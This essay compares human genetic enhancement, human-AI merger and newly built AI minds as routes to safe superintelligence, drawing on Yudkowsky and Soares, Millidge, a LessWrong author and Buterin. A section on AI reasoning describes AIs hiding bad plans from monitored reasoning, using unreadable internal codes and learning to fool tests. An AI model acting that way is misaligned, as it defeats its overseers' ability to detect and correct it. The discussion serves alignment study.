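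Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it can be solved, but only by researchers more capable than today's. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare today's researchers to alchemists, who kept believing they had discovered how to turn lead into gold. Humanity survived the alchemists' mistakes, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a similar mistake about a superintelligent AI to kill everyone.

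Many AI researchers hope that AIs will solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to do so would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and that people couldn't check its answer. They would rather enhance human researchers "one or two steps" beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Einstein worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before anyone could test it with clocks on satellites. Researchers somewhat more capable than Einstein might notice when they were rationalising and learn to expect success only when they were going to succeed.

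Yudkowsky and Soares trust modestly enhanced people because humans come "pre-aligned". The smartest people have the same basic social motives as everyone else, and modest enhancement would not change their emotions or the general design of their brains. They would only have to work out how to build a reliably aligned AI, without having to stay sane while growing into minds millions of times larger.

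Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the enhanced researchers might try to seize power. They think this danger is manageable if the researchers are visibly altruistic from the start, are enhanced slowly, and work in an institution with good incentives. They also say the plan cannot run alongside a race to build superintelligence. The researchers might need decades, so AI companies would have to shut down first.

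This trust is in tension with Yudkowsky's 2009 argument that small errors in an heir's values could ruin the future. He can reply that the researchers would design the superintelligence, not rule the universe themselves. But its designers will have a large influence on what it is aligned with, so flaws in their values could still matter enormously.

### Millidge: enhanced people would be harder to align

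The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in November 2025 that enhanced humans would pose a worse alignment problem than AI. He had in mind a mass programme in which laboratories would make eggs and sperm from stem cells, select and edit embryos by the million, and grow the best in artificial wombs. His extremely rough estimate is that $1 trillion a year would pay for ten million children at $100,000 each, which is about the current cost of fertility treatment with a surrogate mother. Society would soon depend on these people's decisions, so it would need good reasons to trust them.

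He doubts that it would have such reasons. Humans want status and power, they can plot and pretend, and power often makes them worse. The makers of enhanced humans would also have few ways to correct them. If a developer catches an AI lying, she can reload an earlier version, change its training, and test many copies in a simulated world. She can also look inside it for signs of deception without its knowing. Parents who catch their sixteen-year-old lying can do none of this. A developer who succeeds with one AI can also copy it, but every enhanced child would turn out differently, so the makers would have to succeed with each one.

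Experiments with genetic enhancement would be slow, because it would take about twenty years to see how a child turned out, and testing genomes on children would be unethical. Studying existing people would help little, because the enhancement would go far beyond anyone yet observed. Millidge asks what society would do if a tenth of a generation turned out to be brilliant sociopaths, since it could not decently kill them, imprison them all for life or brainwash them.

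He expects the technology to take 15 to 30 years. The enhanced children would then need at least 20 years to grow up, and more time to solve any problem we had set them. He puts the total at at least 40 to 50 years, with their main contribution coming near the end of this century. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* quotes him as calling the delay "the only potential positive" of this route for alignment. It would allow time to study the brain, and the birth of the first enhanced children would give society a decade or two of warning. But if neuroscientists learned enough to inspect and correct a brain, engineers could probably build an AI on the same principles, and the enhanced generation might no longer be needed.

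Millidge also denies that biology gives people special access to human values. He thinks the morals we most want to pass on are mainly cultural and spread through language, so language models can learn them from what people have written. Human descent has not kept values fixed either, and most earlier societies would regard our values as a great decline from theirs.

### Similar beings and slow change

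A detailed answer came from kh, in *kh's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. For at least the next hundred years, kh would raise human abilities and not build AIs cleverer than people. The main argument can be put in three lines:

1. A being's values depend fairly smoothly on its make-up, so a small change in make-up brings only a small change in values.
2. Humanity now has fairly good values.
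3. Therefore a somewhat modified humanity would still have fairly good values.

A parallel argument concerns individuals who grow up in societies like ours. Human beings are the standard by which we judge values, which kh compares to drawing a target around an arrow after it has landed. The best way to hit the target again is to shoot a similar arrow in a similar way. By kh's analogy, a mind that engineers create by a new method is less likely to hit it, because both the mind and the method are very different.

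In another comparison, kh asks you to imagine that you must replace yourself with someone more intelligent. The replacement could be you after a course in linear algebra, you after gene therapy that altered a single variant, or a new mind trained from scratch. Most people would strongly prefer one of the first two. But the comparison treats humanity as one person who improves, whereas the genetic route mostly works by creating new people. It therefore shows at most that a familiar kind of new mind is safer than an unfamiliar one.

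Genetic enhancement would also change society more slowly, giving governments years to respond to each advance. Enhanced children would grow up in many families and countries, under existing laws, and no company would own them. A law that stopped swindlers from cheating the parents of an enhanced genius would probably protect the Amish as well. Enhanced people would need the same air and food as everyone else. They would also be expensive to raise, so ordinary people could find work for a long time, whereas a company can copy a capable AI very cheaply.

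These points answer much of the worry about gradual disempowerment, even if enhanced people are no kinder than we are. They would be weaker if births of enhanced children reached Millidge's figure of ten million a year, but each child would still take two decades to grow up.

Another commenter in the thread disputed Millidge's view of variation, arguing that if 1 per cent of enhanced people were psychopaths, the others could deal with them. The commenter would even be content to leave the future to about ten enhanced clones, provided each had different edits so that they did not all share the same mistake. Variation is a drawback if everyone must be good, but it helps if people have to keep one another in check. A million copies of an AI would lack this safeguard because they would all share any hidden flaw.

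kh would ban the development of AIs with general human abilities, but allows that both routes may be bad. The post also says that if enhanced people killed everyone else, it would be a very bad thing to do, but the future would still be human, and that this is "pretty important". An ordinary person who expected to be among the dead would find little comfort in that.

### How far smoothness reaches

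Smoothness rules out sudden jumps, but many small steps in the same direction could still take people from caring about others to not caring at all, as in the example of Gandhi's pills. kh's conclusion is only about a "somewhat" modified humanity, and the argument gives no reason to trust a greatly modified one.

Millidge mentions IQs in the 300s. On the usual scale, 300 is more than 13 standard deviations above the average, and no one has ever come near it. Researchers estimate the effects of genes from people within the normal range, so we cannot use their estimates to predict what someone so far outside it would want. The researchers that Yudkowsky and Soares hope for would also be smarter than anyone studied so far, but by much less. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far enhancement would go.

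A small change in the wrong place can have a large effect. The iron rod that went through Phineas Gage's head left most of his brain intact, but his friends said he was no longer Gage. The argument works only if a change is small in the respects that affect character, and nobody has a full list of those. Embryo selection is safer in this respect than an injury or an experimental edit because it recombines variants that ordinary people already carry, although nobody has yet carried all the favoured variants at once.

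The premise that humanity has fairly good values also needs a qualification. People mostly behave decently among rough equals, with neighbours, courts and rivals to restrain them. We know much less about how they would treat others whom they could easily overpower, and the record of conquerors is discouraging. kh's case therefore depends on slow change and shared institutions, which would keep power roughly equal while people changed.

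### Whether AI reasoning stays readable

Millidge's case depends heavily on being able to tell what an AI is thinking. Many current systems write out their reasoning in words that developers can read before they answer. Future systems might instead reason in long lists of numbers. Millidge expects researchers to decode these too, because the AI has to pass information to itself between steps, which limits how obscure it can make them. But a code that the AI can use may still be unreadable to researchers.

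What an AI writes can also be misleading. If training penalises it for writing down a bad plan, it may learn to carry out the plan without writing it down.

If monitoring failed, the other advantages Millidge describes would lose much of their value. A developer reloads an earlier version only if she notices something has gone wrong. Millidge concedes that an AI that seems to have improved after more training may only have learned to fool the test.

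He also argues that if we cannot align AIs, over which we have almost complete control, we have no hope of aligning people. This assumes that success depends mainly on control. Parents know next to nothing about neurons and cannot edit their children's memories, but most raise children who would not kill anyone. They succeed because babies are born ready to become attached to people, and later to feel sympathy and shame. Yudkowsky, Soares and kh are relying on that inborn readiness.

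The head start matters most if enhancement is modest. Ordinary upbringing would probably work about as well as it does now for people one or two generations of selection away from us. It would be hard to name an AI of similar importance about which anyone could say the same.

It might not work at all for people many standard deviations beyond anyone alive, and their makers would badly need tools that AI developers have and they don't.

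Those tools are also dangerous if misused, because a company or government that could read and rewrite the minds running an economy would have far more power than any parent. Nobody could read and rewrite the minds of ten million enhanced people, which is a disadvantage if those people turn out badly but a protection against bad leaders.

### One population or two

Another participant in the LessWrong thread asked whether enhancement would split humanity into a very clever group and everyone else. A commenter who had studied the genetic methods expected a "broad continuum" instead. Clinics would adopt new methods slowly and in public view, and older methods would spread while the newest improved. Some parents would only want to prevent disease, some would want slightly higher intelligence, and others as much as they could get.

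Parents would also have limited control over the result. The commenter estimates that the genetic effects we can currently use account for about 20 per cent of differences in IQ. Other genes, chance events in the womb, upbringing and the child's own decisions account for the rest. Parents could raise the expected result but not make every child turn out the same.

The commenter admits that this point needs numbers. If IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points among both enhanced and unenhanced people, and enhancement adds 15 points on average, a random unenhanced person will outscore a random enhanced person about 24 per cent of the time. That falls to 1.7 per cent if enhancement adds 45 points, and to about one in 5,000 if it adds 75. So natural variation alone would keep the groups mixed only if enhancement were modest. With larger enhancements, a continuum would exist only if enough parents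 chose something in between.

Even if enhancement varies along a continuum, people may still split into separate communities. Incomes form a continuum, yet rich and poor people live in different districts and marry within their own group. The commenter would try to prevent such a split by making the technology cheap, and guesses that strong genetic enhancement could eventually cost between $5,000 and $25,000. The state might offer vouchers but would have no say in which traits parents chose, since state control would bring back eugenics.

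### Buterin: merge in order to stay in charge

All these plans depend on superintelligent AI being delayed for decades, which Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin doubts will happen. In *My techno-optimism*, he argues that someone will eventually build it unless a world government can stop every small group from trying. He says people using tools with their hands could not compete with a mind a thousand times faster than theirs.

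One response would be to let a single trusted body build advanced AI. Buterin ran nine small polls on Twitter, and a majority in each preferred a ten-year delay for everyone to a monopoly for one group. Another response would be to have many AIs that balance one another. Buterin thinks this balance would be unstable, based on his experience with Ethereum, where it took deliberate effort to stop one program from dominating the network.

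He explained why in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. If all AIs grow at the same steady rate, a 10 per cent lead stays at 10 per cent, but if growth speeds up as an AI becomes more powerful, the lead widens. For example, suppose each AI's growth rate is proportional to its power and one starts 10 per cent ahead of another. When the weaker AI has grown tenfold, the stronger one will be 11 times as powerful as it.

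Buterin favours merging with AI because even a stable balance between AIs might leave humans as their pets. He would start with tools such as drawing programs in which an artist and an AI revise a picture together. Brain-computer interfaces would come next and cut the time for each exchange from seconds to milliseconds. Biological improvements to the brain and perhaps uploading would follow. He argues that if people gave feedback at every step of a decision, they would have less reason to leave high-level planning to an AI, and the AI would be less likely to act against human values.

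Buterin acknowledges that these changes may be irreversible and may favour powerful people, and that a device that can read and write to a mind is dangerous. He would like open-source developers who care about security to lead the work, and he thinks independent superintelligent AIs would make all of these problems worse. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suspected that merging was a vain hope. That doubt remains, because none of the implants tested since then makes a healthy person think better.

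### Whose values a merged mind would have

*Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that brain implants, uploads and engineered brains would all avoid the alignment problem entirely. A commenter replied by citing Doctor Octopus in the film *Spider-Man 2*, whose mechanical arms contain an AI that takes control of him and turns him evil. This objection applies to people who join their brains to an AI, but not to uploads or engineered brains, since these need not contain a separate AI.

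An AI can do most of a person's thinking without setting her goals, just as a calculator does all of an accountant's arithmetic without influencing what she wants. But an AI that makes plans has much more influence than a calculator. Suppose it considers 10,000 plans and lets her choose among the best three. Picking one plan out of 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits of information, of which her choice supplies only about 1.6 and the AI supplies the rest. If the AI ranked the plans by her values, she has lost nothing and saved a lot of time. If it used other values, she will choose freely among three plans that she might have rejected had she seen the alternatives.

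The human feedback Buterin proposes at every step therefore protects a person's values only if the AI already ranks plans largely as she would. Getting an AI to do that is the alignment problem, which merging does not solve. An implant gives a misaligned AI access to her brain, and she does not need one to use an aligned AI.

A defender of merger can fairly reply that, in the early stages, the AI part could be a simple tool with no goals of its own, and people could test each addition before making the next. Buterin also mentions a proposal to divide an AI into separate parts for interpreting information, making plans and carrying them out, with various people giving feedback in between, so that no single part would decide everything. But he wants merged people to be able to compete with an independent superintelligence, so their AI parts would have to be about as capable as the rival, and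 presumably about as hard to align. The living brain would also slow them down. If the AI part thinks a thousand times faster, it would experience one second of human hesitation as a wait of nearly 17 minutes, and people who skipped the hesitation would have an advantage.

After some years, a person and the AI she had merged with might agree about everything. The AI might have learned what she wanted, or she might have come to want what it suggested. She could not tell which by introspection, because she would feel equally sure in both cases. Switching the AI off for a while would help her tell, as long as she could still manage without it.

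No one knows how to make an upload with no AI part. Such an upload might appeal to both sides of the argument over enhancement, because it would start with a human being's values and engineers could pause it, copy it and restore an earlier version. But these powers are much more disturbing when they apply to a person, since whoever ran the computer could keep restoring her until she agreed with them.

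### The routes side by side

People could also take these routes one after another. Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced people to make newly built minds safe, and Buterin expects biological improvements to be part of merging. The order matters because a society that starts with modest genetic enhancement can still decide later whether to merge or build a superintelligence, but it may be unable to make any further decisions if it builds a superintelligence first and gets it wrong.

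| | Genetic route | Merger | Successor minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who changes? | Later generations; the parents stay as they are | The living people who join | Nobody; developers make new minds |
| Who consents? | Parents, on behalf of their children | Each person, though earlier steps may affect later decisions | Developers and perhaps governments; most people have no direct say |
| How fast? | One step per generation; at least 40 to 50 years for a large effect, by Millidge's estimate | Unknown; each implant needs surgery, and none yet improves a healthy person's thinking | Months for each new model |
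| Can people reverse it? | Not for the child; later parents can stop selecting | Perhaps for an implant; not for brain tissue that surgeons have removed | Yes, while people still control the AI |
| How do values pass on? | Through upbringing, in a familiar kind of brain | Through the person's own memories and desires, and through the design of the AI part | Through training on human writing and on the developers' instructions |
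| How can this fail? | Selection goes far beyond known people, or a small enhanced group takes power | The AI part ranks the options by other values, or gradually changes what the person wants | The AI learns to describe human values without caring about them, and nobody notices in time |
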